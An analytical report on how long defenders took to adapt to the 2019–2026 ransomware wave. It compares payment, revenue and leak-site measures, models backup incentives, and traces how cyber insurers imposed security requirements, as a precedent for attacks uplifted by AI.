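# How long defenders take to adapt to a new kind of attack: the ransomware wave of 2019–2023 and what it suggests about AI

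## What a defensive lag is and how to measure it

In computer security, a defensive lag is the time between the first wide use of a new kind of attack and the arrival of a response that works. A well-documented case is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. From 2019 to 2023, it grew into one of the most damaging forms of cybercrime. Attackers are now gaining new capabilities from artificial intelligence, and we can study the ransomware wave to see how long defenders took to adapt last time.

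People have long observed that attackers tend to get a head start. *How Changing Technology Affects Security*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2012), explains why with the example of the getaway car. At the end of the horse-and-buggy era, a bank robber with a new car could use it right away. The town's police had to decide that they needed one, find the budget, choose it, buy it and train people, and if only one town did this, the robber could move to the next. Schneier thought police forces spent most of a decade catching up with internet crime for much the same reason. Attackers don't always get a head start, though. His counterexample is fingerprinting, which helped the police immediately without helping criminals.

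An *offensive capability* is a technique, tool or business method that lets attackers do more harm, or do it more cheaply, than before. An *effective response* is a defence deployed widely enough to bring a stated measure of harm down and keep it down. The *defensive lag* is the time from the first wide use of the capability to the effective response. The *harm window* is the period in which harm stays above its earlier level because defence has not caught up. The lag ends when harm begins a lasting decline, but the window stays open until harm returns to its earlier level, which may take years or never happen. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes something similar to the harm window, a "critical transition period" in which attackers with advanced AI exploit old code that defenders are still patching.

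### When the clock starts and stops

The length of a defensive lag depends on which events we choose as its start and end. For ransomware, this choice can even determine whether the lag is positive or negative.

The defensive lag for ransomware could be measured from any of several dates. Two Columbia University researchers, Adam Young and Moti Yung, described the attack at a conference in 1996, as they recall in *Cryptovirology* (2017). Criminals first tried it at modest scale between about 2005 and 2010, according to *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017), and it became prominent in 2013 with CryptoLocker, a strain that took payment in Bitcoin. Around 2018, attackers shifted from single computers to the networks of large organisations.

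The end of a lag is no easier to date than the start. By 2004 Young and Yung were recommending diligent backups, which remain a standard defence. If the lag runs from CryptoLocker to when a defence exists, it is minus nine years. That result is absurd, but it shows that the existence of a defence is a very poor guide to when the harm will end. If the lag instead ends when the defence is widely deployed, it had not ended by June 2017, when only 37% of the people in a survey that Laszka and colleagues cite made backups at least monthly.

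The definition above starts the lag at first wide use because the years before it contain little harm to measure. Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life* explains that extortionists in 1996 had no channel that was hard to monitor and no way to take money outside financial regulation. The definition ends the lag at a lasting fall in harm because that is what people care about. The drawback is that nobody can tell when a fall begins whether it will last. Ransom payments dipped in 2022, and an observer could have taken that as the end of the lag, but payments rose 77% the following year, according to FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit.

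### Where the time goes

Before a lag can end, defenders have to recognise the problem, gain a reason to act, build and deploy a defence, and then cope with how attackers respond. These stages overlap, and an existing defence can go unused through most of them.

Ransomware took over 20 years to gain worldwide recognition as a threat, by Young and Yung's count. They met people who insisted that no victim would ever pay, and an expert on computer viruses dismissed their 2004 book as being of "little practical use".

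Knowing about a threat still gives nobody a reason to spend money on it. Laszka and colleagues put this into a model in which an organisation chooses its backup effort *b*, roughly how often it backs up. Each unit of effort costs *C*. A random failure costs *F/b*, since the longer ago the last backup was, the more data the organisation loses. A factor *β* stands for the human habit of giving future losses less than their full weight. With no attackers about, the best choice is

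b = √(βF / C)

Now let attackers break in with probability *V* and cause a further data loss of *L/b* where the victim does not pay. An organisation that means to refuse payment then chooses

b = √(β(F + VL) / C)

Before the attacks begin, *V* is zero, so organisations have no extra reason to back up, however well known the threat is. They may also procrastinate after the attacks begin. An organisation that counts future losses at half their value does only about 71% of the backing up it would do if it counted them in full. If the ransom is low enough, the organisation plans to pay it and leaves its backups as they were. Incentives are a further problem, because each organisation pays for its own backups, while widespread backups protect everyone by making attacks less profitable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) suggests that governments should lower the cost of defence or make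 organisations bear the costs that their poor defences impose on society.

Defences often take longer to deploy than to build. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, followed three software flaws through the records of the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of intrusions. In every case a fix was available at least a month before the intrusions that victims reported. One flaw, in a program that came with common web servers, became public in February 1996, and instructions for correcting it followed within weeks. Intrusions rose sharply only in August, after someone had written a script that let unskilled attackers exploit the flaw, and they continued until November 1998. Attackers had about six months to exploit a flaw in the internet's naming system, even though one would expect its administrators to be more careful. The reports came only from sites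 that chose to make them, and both attackers and defenders lose interest in old flaws, so the data are a poor guide to exactly how intrusions rose and fell, but these limits are unlikely to explain the slow deployment.

The *patch gap* is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on the systems that need it, and it persists. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a paper by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, tracked Microsoft Exchange mail servers after a fix was released in February 2023. The number of exploitable servers barely changed over the following months, and from June about 10% remained unpatched. Criminals usually have a working attack on their forums within a week of a critical fix. Schneier points out that large organisations test updates before installing them because an update can break the systems it is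 meant to protect, so not all of the delay is negligence.

According to the NCSC, businesses had been getting better at handling ransomware since 2018, while criminals refined their methods in response. Criminals began using *double extortion*, in which they encrypt a victim's files and also threaten to publish stolen copies. Backups can restore the files but don't remove the threat to publish. Some gangs have gone on to *data-theft extortion*, in which they encrypt nothing and demand payment only for not publishing. Whether this extends the old lag or starts a new one depends on how broadly one defines the capability. Counting each technique separately gives a series of short lags, while treating extortion through break-ins as a single capability gives one long lag. Either method is valid, but their figures are not interchangeable.

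### How a ransomware attack works

Most attacks begin with no particular victim in mind. Criminals gain access to many computer networks through deceptive emails, stolen passwords and unpatched machines, then pick out the organisations worth extorting. Specialists known as initial access brokers do much of this sorting. They check that the access works, estimate the company's size and value, and sell the access, typically for thousands of dollars.

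The buyer is often an *affiliate*, the criminal who carries out the attack. The affiliate spreads from the first machine through the rest of the network, copies sensitive data and then encrypts the files. The encryption is hard to undo because the malware carries only the key used to encrypt, while the attacker keeps the key needed to decrypt, an idea Young and Yung described in 1996.

Attackers usually get their ransomware from someone else. Under *ransomware-as-a-service*, developers supply it to affiliates for a share of the ransom. According to the NCSC, that share was about 45% until competition between groups pushed it down. The developers commonly also provide a platform for negotiating with victims and a *leak site*, a web page where the gang names victims and publishes stolen data. Developers and affiliates can be loosely connected. The LockBit group, for example, denied responsibility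 for an attack on Royal Mail, the British postal company, until it had worked out which of its affiliates had done it. A few groups keep most of the work in-house. The group behind the Conti ransomware paid most of its operators a salary plus commission.

Many victims notice nothing until their files are locked. They then negotiate or refuse to, and the attackers may list those who refuse on the leak site. Victims who pay do so in cryptocurrency. Other services split the money into smaller transactions to make it hard to trace, and convert it into ordinary currency.

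### Revenue can fall while attacks rise

What the criminals earn is the product of three numbers:

criminal revenue = number of attacks × payment rate × average payment

The *payment rate* is the share of victims who pay. Suppose that in one year gangs carry out 1,000 attacks, half of the victims pay, and the average payment is $200,000. Revenue is $100 million. The next year there are 1,500 attacks, but only a quarter of the victims pay, and the average payment rises to $240,000. Now 375 victims pay, and revenue falls 10% to $90 million even though attacks rose 50%. But the number of victims who refuse, and have to rebuild their systems without the attacker's key, has risen from 500 to 1,125, so any claim that defenders had a better year needs to specify which defenders. Something similar seems to have happened in 2025, when payments fell 8% and claimed victims rose 50%, according to Infosecurity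 Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

Criminals can have reason to attack more even when fewer victims pay, because attacks cost little compared with ransoms. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (Galinkin, 2021) models the expected profit from an attack as *px − c*, where *p* is the chance of being paid, *x* the payment and *c* the cost of the attack. Galinkin estimated the cost at $4,200. Survey figures put the share of attacks that succeed in encrypting data at 54% and the share of those victims who pay at 56%. That makes *p* about 0.30, so ransoms above roughly $13,900 are profitable on average. Average payments at the time were 12 to 22 times that. The payment rate among successfully attacked victims would have had to drop below 5% to eliminate the profit. The cost is a rough estimate from criminal price lists, and the model leaves out the risk of arrest. Still,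 the margin is wide enough that a falling payment rate can cut revenue for years before attacks become unprofitable.

The identity holds only when all three numbers describe the same set of victims. In practice they tend to come from different places.

### What each measure misses

A ransomware attack may be recorded by the police, the firm that cleans up after it, the gang's own website, or the ledger on which the payment appears. Each source includes some victims and misses others. This matters little for measuring a lag if the missing share stays steady, because the trend is still visible, but a change in that share can distort the trend.

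**Traced payments.** Cryptocurrency transactions sit on a public ledger, so a tracing firm that knows a gang's addresses can add up the payments they received. These firms rarely label innocent money as criminal, but they miss a good deal of criminal money. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, describes a test of data from Chainalysis, the firm behind the most widely cited totals, on three known criminal services, none of them a ransomware gang. False positives never exceeded 0.15%, but the firm had identified only 25%, 79% and 95% of the sampled addresses. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) gives a starker example from a ransomware strain called DeadBolt. An analyst using the payment addresses that internet scanning services had picked up would have estimated its takings at $63,000, but a near-complete count showed that those addresses covered only 2.6% of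 victims' payments.

Investigators keep finding addresses that received ransom payments, so the totals for past years grow. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), from Chainalysis, describes its figures as lower-bound estimates. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) notes that the total for 2020 rose from $350 million to $983 million. The latest year looks too good because its total has had less time to be revised upward. The 8% fall in payments reported for 2025 compares a first count of $820 million with a 2024 total that Chainalysis had already raised from $813 million to $892 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The first count for 2025 was about 1% higher than the first count for 2024.

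FinCEN's figures come from reports that financial institutions file, so they are a useful check on the tracing firms' figures. But they cover only the payments that an institution noticed and reported.

Leak-site counts are public, quick to collect and international. Müller and Yannikos (2026), in *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data*, assembled 27,629 posts from 325 groups. They caution that some attacks never appear on the sites and that some posts are false or recycled. The larger problem is that victims who pay mostly stay off the sites. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, and gangs post every victim who refuses to pay and no one else. If the payment rate drops from 50% to 25%, the count rises from 500 to 750 without one additional attack. A leak-site count can therefore grow because a defence is working. Curated Intel's *The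 Difficulties and Dubiousness of Darkweb Data Leaks Sites* (2022) notes that analysts without their own incident data can hardly tell whether attacks are rising or falling.

Incident-response firms, which victims hire to investigate, recover and negotiate, see the negotiations directly and work with both victims who pay and victims who refuse. Their clients are the organisations that can afford them, so large companies are overrepresented. Payment rates show how much the choice of victims matters. For 2024, Rapid7's *The 2024 Ransomware Landscape* (2025) quotes 32% from Coveware, a response firm, while Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives 63.8% from Chainalysis. Either series can show a trend, but joining the two would create a false collapse or surge.

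In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) estimated how many attacks such records miss. They matched victims' names across police reports, one response firm's cases and leak sites in the Netherlands for 2019 to 2022. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. If independent lists of 60 and 40 victims share 20 names, the longer list contains half of the shorter one, and so presumably half of all victims, which puts the total at 120. They used three lists and allowed for some dependence between them. Only about 40% of attacks on medium-sized and large companies appeared in any of the three sources. For small companies, the estimate of unseen attacks ranged from about 1,300 to 7,100, which is too wide to be of much use.

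Insurance claims measure losses in money, often including recovery and lost business as well as any ransom, but they omit victims without a policy and losses too small to claim. They also shift when insurers change their terms or their customers, so a fall in claims can result from fewer attacks or merely from stricter policies.

**Total economic damage** comes closest to what most people mean by harm, but it is the hardest measure to estimate because it requires pricing idle factories, cancelled operations and months of repair. Estimates from industry and police differ widely. Ransom totals are a poor substitute. ASIS's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* reports that the casino company MGM Resorts paid no ransom after an attack in 2023 and put its damage at over $100 million. Such an attack adds nothing to ransom totals, so the lag in ransom payments can end before the lag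 in damage does.

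## The ransomware wave, from its rise to late 2026

### From fixed prices to negotiation

Until about 2016, ransomware mostly spread automatically to whatever computers it could reach and demanded much the same amount from every victim. Few people paid, partly because they distrusted the criminals and partly because they didn't know how to buy cryptocurrency. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that followed the payments to ten strains and found about $16 million from 19,750 likely victims, a little over $800 each. Another study traced $80 million to the later Conti strain alone.

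Ransoms rose once attackers began targeting whole organisations around 2018. A company with idle factories will pay far more than a family that has lost its photographs, and attackers could set each ransom according to what the victim seemed able to afford. According to Meurs and colleagues, the average payment in the cases of one professional negotiator rose from about $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. Koven (2022), testifying to the US Senate for Chainalysis, gave averages of $25,000 for 2019, $88,000 for 2020 and $121,000 for 2021. The median transfer was still only about $6,000, so a minority of very large payments must have pulled up the average while attacks with small ransoms continued.

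Double extortion spread from late 2019, when a gang called Maze began publishing the files of victims who refused to pay. Ransom demands more than doubled between the third and fourth quarters of that year, according to Coveware's *Ransomware Quarterly Reports*, and by the third quarter of 2020 attackers were relying more heavily on stolen data, though encryption was still the main source of pressure. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) reports that the threat to publish worked very well in those years, because victims could not tell what the attackers had taken and many saw payment as a practical way to end the problem.

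Ransomware-as-a-service let many more criminals use these methods, but the money stayed concentrated in a few strains. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) identifies 267 strains in reports from financial institutions. The ten largest accounted for about $1.5 billion over the three years, including about $395 million for ALPHV/BlackCat. Ransomware rose from around 1% of publicly reported cyber incidents at businesses in 2016 to 40% in 2024, according to a count that Meurs and colleagues cite.

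### What the gangs earned

Chainalysis keeps revising its yearly totals after publishing them, so the table shows an earlier and a later figure for each year alongside FinCEN's totals.

| Year | Chainalysis, earlier figure | Chainalysis, later figure | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $694 million | more than $820 million | – |
| 2021 | $712 million | $983 million | – |
| 2022 | about $457 million | $567 million | about $620 million |
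| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.23–1.25 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | $734 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | $900 million or so expected | – |

The earlier figures for 2020 and 2021 are Koven's, from May 2022. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story* gives the totals as of early 2024. It puts ransom payments in 2022 at $567 million, $416 million less than the year before, which implies $983 million for 2021. *Showing the Receipts* gives the same $983 million for 2020, so one of the two probably has the wrong year, but Infosecurity Magazine puts both 2020 and 2021 somewhat above 2025. ASIS notes that Chainalysis had raised its 2022 figure by 24%, so the first estimate must have been about $457 million. For the 2023 peak, TechTarget gives $1.25 billion and MEXC's *On-chain Ransomware Payments Declined to $820 Million in 2025*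 gives $1.23 billion. The latest figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026).

Payments fell by about 42% in 2022, more than doubled in 2023 and fell again in 2024. FinCEN's totals follow the same pattern from 2022 on, with a drop of about a third in 2024. These totals are also imperfect, because they include attempted payments and sometimes count several transfers for one incident. Still, both series peak in 2023 despite their different flaws.

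Estimates rise after publication because linking a receiving address to a gang can take years, particularly when the victim tells nobody. Chainalysis has raised its first figures for 2024 and 2023 by about 10% and 14%, and its May 2022 figure for 2021 by 38%. For cryptocurrency crime of all kinds, *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* says the estimates grow by an average of 25% from one annual report to the next.

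Revisions of this size mean that the latest comparison can't show whether revenue is still falling. If the 2025 total is revised upward as much as the 2024 total was, it will reach about $900 million and payments will have been flat. If it is revised as much as the 2022 total was, it will pass $1 billion and payments will have risen. The drop from the 2023 peak is much more certain, since the 2024 total would have to rise by about another 40% to erase it.

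### Who pays depends on who is counted

The share of victims who pay began to fall long before total payments did. About 85% of Coveware's clients paid in early 2019. By the last quarter of 2022, 37% did, a drop Coveware credited to spending on security and backups. The payment rate reached 23% in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was still close to its lowest level, with nearly 80% of cases ending without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The payment rate had risen slightly that quarter, but by no more than it usually moves.

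Chainalysis's payment rates are far higher than Coveware's for most of this period. Computing lists them as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024, before a drop to about 28% in 2025. By comparison, barely a third of Coveware's clients were paying by the end of 2022. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives 62.8% for 2024, and the rounded 63% in Infosecurity Magazine suggests this figure is correct.

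The two firms count different victims. Coveware counts how many of its clients in a given quarter paid a ransom. Chainalysis sees payments on the ledger but not negotiations, and it gets its number of victims from eCrime.ch, a service that collects claims from leak sites. Its payment rate appears to compare the payments it traces with that number of victims. That would push the rate up, because many gangs that demand small ransoms don't run a leak site. A small business that pays one of these gangs shows up on the ledger, while one that refuses may not be recorded anywhere. The median payment that Chainalysis traced in 2024 was $12,738, and the median among Coveware's paying clients at the end of 2025 was $325,000, so the overlap between the two groups can't be large.

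The sharp fall in the payment rate in 2025 needs the same caution. Leak-site claims are public at once, while payments take years to trace, so the latest rate will look too low at first. Chainalysis says only that the rate "potentially" reached a record low. The 2024 rate is also uncertain. When Chainalysis published its first results for that year, CryptoSlate's *Crypto ransomware revenue drops 35% to $813 million in 2024* reported that 30% of victims had paid, but the figure for 2024 that appeared a year later was 63%. The two figures almost certainly don't measure the same thing. If the 30% is the better guide to 2024, the payment rate barely changed in 2025.

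Other sources give a wider range of payment rates. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) cites data from the security company Proofpoint that put the share of victims who pay at 54% worldwide and 58% in Britain. In the Netherlands, Meurs and colleagues combined police records with one response firm's cases and found that 119 of 481 organisations attacked from 2019 to 2022 had paid, or 24.7%. Coveware's clients did not refuse that often until about 2025. None of these figures can be taken as the true payment rate. Coveware's is the most useful for dating the change, because the firm has counted in roughly the same way since 2019, but more of its clients now face only a threat to publish data, which victims seldom pay to prevent.

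### Fewer payers, larger payments

With Chainalysis's numbers for 2024 and 2025, the revenue identity gives the change in the average payment. Claimed attacks rose by 50%, the payment rate fell from 63% to 28%, and revenue fell by 8%:

0.92 = 1.50 × (28 / 63) × change in average payment

change in average payment = 0.92 / 0.667 ≈ 1.38

The average payment would then have risen by about 38%. For every 1,000 attacks in 2024, 630 victims paid and 370 refused. The corresponding figures for 2025 are 1,500 attacks, with 420 victims paying and 1,080 refusing. The number of paying victims fell by a third, but the gangs made up most of the lost money by collecting more from each victim who paid.

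Over the same year, the median payment rose by 368%, to $59,556. The large gap between this rise and the change in the average suggests that many of the smallest payments disappeared from the data, either because small victims stopped paying or because nobody has yet traced their payments. If all payments had simply gone up, the median and the average would have risen more or less together.

The reliability of the 38% figure depends on where the payment rate comes from. If Chainalysis calculates the rate by dividing traced payments by claimed victims, multiplying it by claimed victims just gives back the number of traced payments. Errors in the leak-site count then cancel, and the calculation shows only that the firm traced a third fewer payments, with a larger average size. If the rate comes from some other group of victims, the errors don't cancel and the figure could be badly wrong. Coveware's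 rates were 32% for 2024 and 23% for the third quarter of 2025. Using them in the same equation gives a fall of about 15% in the average payment. A full year and a single quarter are not strictly comparable, but the example shows that mixing sources can change even the direction of the result.

### Records on the leak sites

The number of victims that gangs name on their leak sites has kept climbing. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* counted 977 in the first quarter of 2024, a record 2,416 in the last quarter of 2025 and 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026. Three separate counts show a new record in the third quarter of 2026. Check Point counted 2,830 victims (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). The security firm GuidePoint counted 2,760, up 75% in a year (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More,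 GuidePoint Finds*). Comparitech, a consumer research firm, counted 2,627, up 61% (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

These are the gangs' own claims. Victims had confirmed only 247 of the attacks on Comparitech's list, or about 9%. A gang called DeadLock posted most of its victims in a single batch in July, and those attacks appear to have been older cases. One intrusion can also produce several entries. After the South African technology company MIP Holdings paid to have its stolen data deleted, a gang called The Gentlemen began listing MIP's clients as well.

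Posts can also increase because fewer victims pay, as SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less* notes. Poddar (2026), in *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*, puts the 2025 total at nearly 8,000 posts, up 50%. If gangs posted every victim who refused to pay and nobody else, Chainalysis's payment rates would imply that attacks fell by about 23%, because the share of victims refusing rose from 37% to 72%. Coveware's rates would imply that attacks rose by about 32%, because the share refusing rose only from 68% to 77%. Real gangs don't follow this rule so strictly, but the 50% rise in posts still shouldn't be treated as the growth in attacks.

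The 2026 record is harder to explain by more victims refusing to pay. Coveware's payment rate hardly moved between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, so by its figures extra refusals could have raised the number of posts by only 2% or 3%. Among GuidePoint's own clients, the share that paid fell from 50% to just under 21%, which would account for most of the increase, but that comparison is based on about 15 payments in total. Attacks themselves probably increased, perhaps with help from AI.

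Nearly all of the increase came after June 2026. Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender counted 4,641 claimed attacks in the first half of the year, only 6% more than a year earlier. The surge also came from a wider set of attackers. In the third quarter, 117 gangs named at least one victim, 42 of them for the first time. The ten most active gangs' share of victims fell from 71% in the first quarter to 49% in the third.

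Although revenue is stagnating, attackers have an economic reason to continue because break-ins have become cheaper. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to Darkweb IQ figures quoted by Chainalysis. The brokers who sell this access received at least $14 million in 2025, while ransomware gangs took in nearly 58 times as much. Cheap access makes small companies worth attacking. By late 2025, groups such as Akira and Qilin had shifted towards mid-sized firms, which are more likely to pay than large ones, according to ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands*.

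Reports to the US Treasury are less alarming, at least up to 2024. FinCEN recorded 1,403 incidents in 2021, 1,206 in 2022, 1,512 in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024. Most of these involve a payment or an attempted one, so they mostly leave out the victims named on leak sites. Ransomware became less profitable in 2024, with the amount paid down by a third, but incidents fell by only 2%.

### Costs that payments leave out

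In 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries. It did an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in economic damage, making it the costliest cyber event in British history. That is three times all the money Chainalysis traced to ransomware gangs that year. Attacks on the retailer Marks & Spencer and the dialysis company DaVita also did harm that ransom totals don't measure. The DaVita attack exposed the records of almost 2.7 million patients. An attack on a major supplier to the grocery chain Whole Foods left some shops with empty shelves for days, The Record reports.

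Smaller cases show the same gap. Meurs and colleagues describe a Dutch organisation without backups that paid €10,000 in 2021. The attackers then demanded about €1.3 million more, saying the price was per server. The organisation refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery, but the ledger would show only the €10,000. These amounts were slightly altered to protect the victim, but recovery clearly cost hundreds of times the ransom it paid.

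Refusing to pay helps future victims by making the crime less profitable, but the current victim's systems may be down for longer and it may spend more on repairs. There is no reliable yearly series for total damage, and one would be hard to interpret because a single attack as damaging as the one on Jaguar Land Rover could outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

### The lag by each measure

If we count from 2018, when ransomware attackers moved to targeting whole organisations, the time defenders took to adapt depends heavily on which measure we use for the end point.

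The share of victims who paid a ransom was the fastest measure to improve. In the last quarter of 2020, Coveware found fewer companies paying criminals who held stolen data, and by the end of 2022 the overall payment rate was less than half its early 2019 level. By this measure, defenders took two to four years to adapt. But the payment rate measures how victims respond to an attack rather than how much harm attacks do, so it can fall while the number of victims rises.

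Ransomware revenue peaked in 2023, fell in 2024 and remained below the peak in 2025. The decline took about six years to begin, or a little over four counting from the spread of double extortion in late 2019. Both figures are provisional, because revenue has been below its peak for only two years, with no clear further decline in the second, and an earlier fall in 2022 was followed by a new record. The harm window also remains open on this measure, because gangs still collect far more than they did before 2018.

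Victim counts have shown no lasting decline. More than eight years after attackers shifted to targeting organisations, the number of victims listed on leak sites is at a record. Part of the long rise comes from more victims refusing to pay and from gangs inventing or recycling claims, so the true number of victims has risen less steeply. But listings have nearly tripled since early 2024, and the error would have to be very large for the true number to have fallen.

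Any figure from two years to more than eight is thus defensible for the ransomware lag, depending on the measure. The best estimate is six years when measured by criminals' income, but the lag has not ended when measured by an organisation's chance of being attacked.

### Was anything technically new?

Meurs and colleagues argue that ransomware rose because of changes in negotiation, not innovative attacks. Average payments grew almost 200-fold while the methods of breaking in stayed much the same. Most incidents begin with stolen passwords, which criminals obtain through deceptive emails or buy in established markets. When gangs exploit software flaws, they typically use kinds that programmers have known about for decades. If Meurs and colleagues are right, ransomware may be a poor precedent for attackers who gain a new technical capability.

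Their evidence on pricing is good. In the Dutch cases, victims paid more often after a high opening demand and a discount than after a low fixed demand. This reflects who ends up negotiating, since attackers bargain only with victims who seem worth the time, and many victims who don't intend to pay never reply. The team also studied 237 published negotiations with 23 gangs. Nobody paid in exchanges of ten messages or fewer, while about 45% paid in exchanges of more than 100. A long conversation is probably more a sign that the victim was willing to consider paying than a cause of payment. Either way, negotiating let gangs charge rich victims more than poor ones.

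"Deteriorating negotiation outcomes" is a less convincing description of the whole rise. The early victims were often individuals or small firms, while later ones included large companies, so the average payment would have risen sharply even if every type of victim had bargained as well as before. Outcomes also didn't get worse for everyone, since Coveware's clients went from mostly paying to mostly not paying. The average covers only victims who pay, so it can rise when those facing small ransoms stop paying, as seems to have happened in 2025.

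Ransomware also still counts as an offensive capability despite the objection, because the category includes business methods that make harm easier to cause or larger, as ransomware-as-a-service and double extortion plainly did. But the objection does change what the six-year figure measures. Backups, software updates and stronger logins all existed before 2018, so defenders had almost nothing to invent. They spent those years installing known defences, finding the money and the motive to do so, and learning when not to pay a ransom.

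The lag could be longer for a capability that needs a defence nobody has built yet, because defenders would first have to invent it. It could also be shorter if the attack relies on a software flaw, since installing the fix stops the attack on that machine. Ransomware was harder to stop because no update can remove a criminal business model, and gangs that lost income from encryption could turn to stolen data or smaller victims. The ransomware record is most useful as a precedent for attacks that make old weaknesses easier to exploit, where the defence is already known and the delay lies in getting people to use it.

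## Insurance: higher prices and security requirements, 2020–2022

Insurers were well placed to make companies install defences they had been putting off. In return for a yearly premium, a cyber insurer covers much of the cost of an attack, typically including lost business, repairs, legal claims and any ransom. When ransomware made attacks more expensive, insurers began to lose money, which gave them a reason to demand better security. They began doing so in earnest around the start of 2021, roughly two years after ransomware claims began rising.

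### Why insurers waited

MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues (2023) traced this delay in *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They interviewed 65 insurers, brokers, incident responders, officials and others between September 2021 and February 2022. Cyber policies began in the 1990s, mainly to cover the costs of stolen personal data. They were profitable, so new insurers entered the market in the 2010s and competed by cutting prices and asking fewer questions. Insurers that insisted on better security lost customers, because brokers could always find another insurer that didn't. One underwriter, who decides whom to insure and on what terms, recalled that companies with terrible security could answer "no" to every question on the application form and still get a policy.

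Ransomware made claims much larger because it stopped businesses from operating and most policyholders had no reliable offline backups. The insurance broker Aon recorded a 323% increase in ransomware claims among its clients between early 2019 and late 2021. At first, insurers absorbed the losses rather than raise prices and lose market share.

An insurer's *loss ratio* is its claims costs divided by its premiums. S&P Global (2021) found that the ratio for US cyber insurance rose by more than 25 percentage points in 2020, to 72.8%. Insurers also have to pay staff and brokers out of their premiums, and many of the largest US insurers lost money on cyber policies in 2020 and 2021. Some did much better than average, including Zurich, whose ratio was 46.7%. Zurich credited this to its work with security firms.

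### Higher prices, less cover, more conditions

Insurers began offering less cover in late 2020. Some cut their maximum from $10 million per policy to $5 million, according to the head of the insurer Cowbell Cyber. Others stopped insuring schools and local governments, and prices doubled in a year for some public bodies. An underwriting manager at AXA XL, one of the largest cyber insurers, told Jacobs and Javed (2022) that the company was reassessing every policy it had sold and that its price increases in 2022 averaged more than 100%. A brokers' association reported a smaller average increase of 27.5% for the first quarter of 2022.

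Total cyber insurance premiums rose from $4.1 billion in 2020 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market*, which uses data that insurers file with US state regulators. The number of policies, however, fell by 6.8% in 2021 and was still below its 2020 level in 2022. Among insurers based in the US, the average premium per policy rose about 2.7-fold from 2020 to 2022. A shift towards larger policies may explain part of that increase, but higher prices must account for most of it.

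Insurers also started demanding particular defences. The most important were off-site backups and multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. By late 2021 nearly every organisation needed both to get ransomware cover, except very small firms and some small firms in low-risk industries. Many insurers also wanted prompt software updates, email filtering, and endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches computers for signs of intrusion and can isolate them.

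### How a loss becomes a security requirement

Insurers' demands spread slowly because a policy usually fixes the price and conditions for a year. Suppose an insurer decides at the end of 2020 to require MFA, after ransomware attacks on several manufacturers it covers. Another manufacturer that renewed its policy just before the change keeps its old terms until December 2021. At renewal, it has to answer a long questionnaire about its defences, and the insurer scans its internet-facing systems for the openings that criminals look for. If it has no MFA, the insurer can refuse to cover it, limit its ransomware cover, or sell it a policy on condition that it installs MFA within 30 or 60 days. One underwriter told MacColl and colleagues that companies without the right controls were going away to install them and returning two or three months later.

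If renewals are spread evenly over the year, the average policyholder faces the new terms six months after the insurer adopts them, and the last one faces them after a year. Installation can add up to three months, for a total delay of up to 15 months. Insurers that changed their terms in early 2021 would have reached all their customers by about spring 2022, roughly three years after claims began to rise. The renewal cycle explains only a little over a third of that time. Most of the delay came earlier, when insurers were still competing for customers instead of setting conditions.

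Insurers can act faster when they monitor customers between renewals. After a critical flaw in Microsoft Exchange mail servers became public in 2021, one insurer scanned all its policyholders, found about 750 with the flaw, and phoned and emailed them. Within a couple of weeks only five or six were still vulnerable, according to an underwriter there. The NCSC found about 10% of Exchange servers still unpatched months after a fix for a later flaw. The flaws were different and the underwriter had reason to pick a flattering example, but the comparison suggests that organizations can patch considerably sooner when the warning comes from someone who will help fix the problem.

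Security requirements do little if policyholders only pretend to meet them. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a customer's policy because the customer had misrepresented its use of MFA before a ransomware attack. Chubb, another insurer, introduced terms that make customers bear more of the loss if they leave known software flaws unpatched for too long. Several insurers told MacColl and colleagues that they preferred to avoid such measures and keep good relations with their clients.

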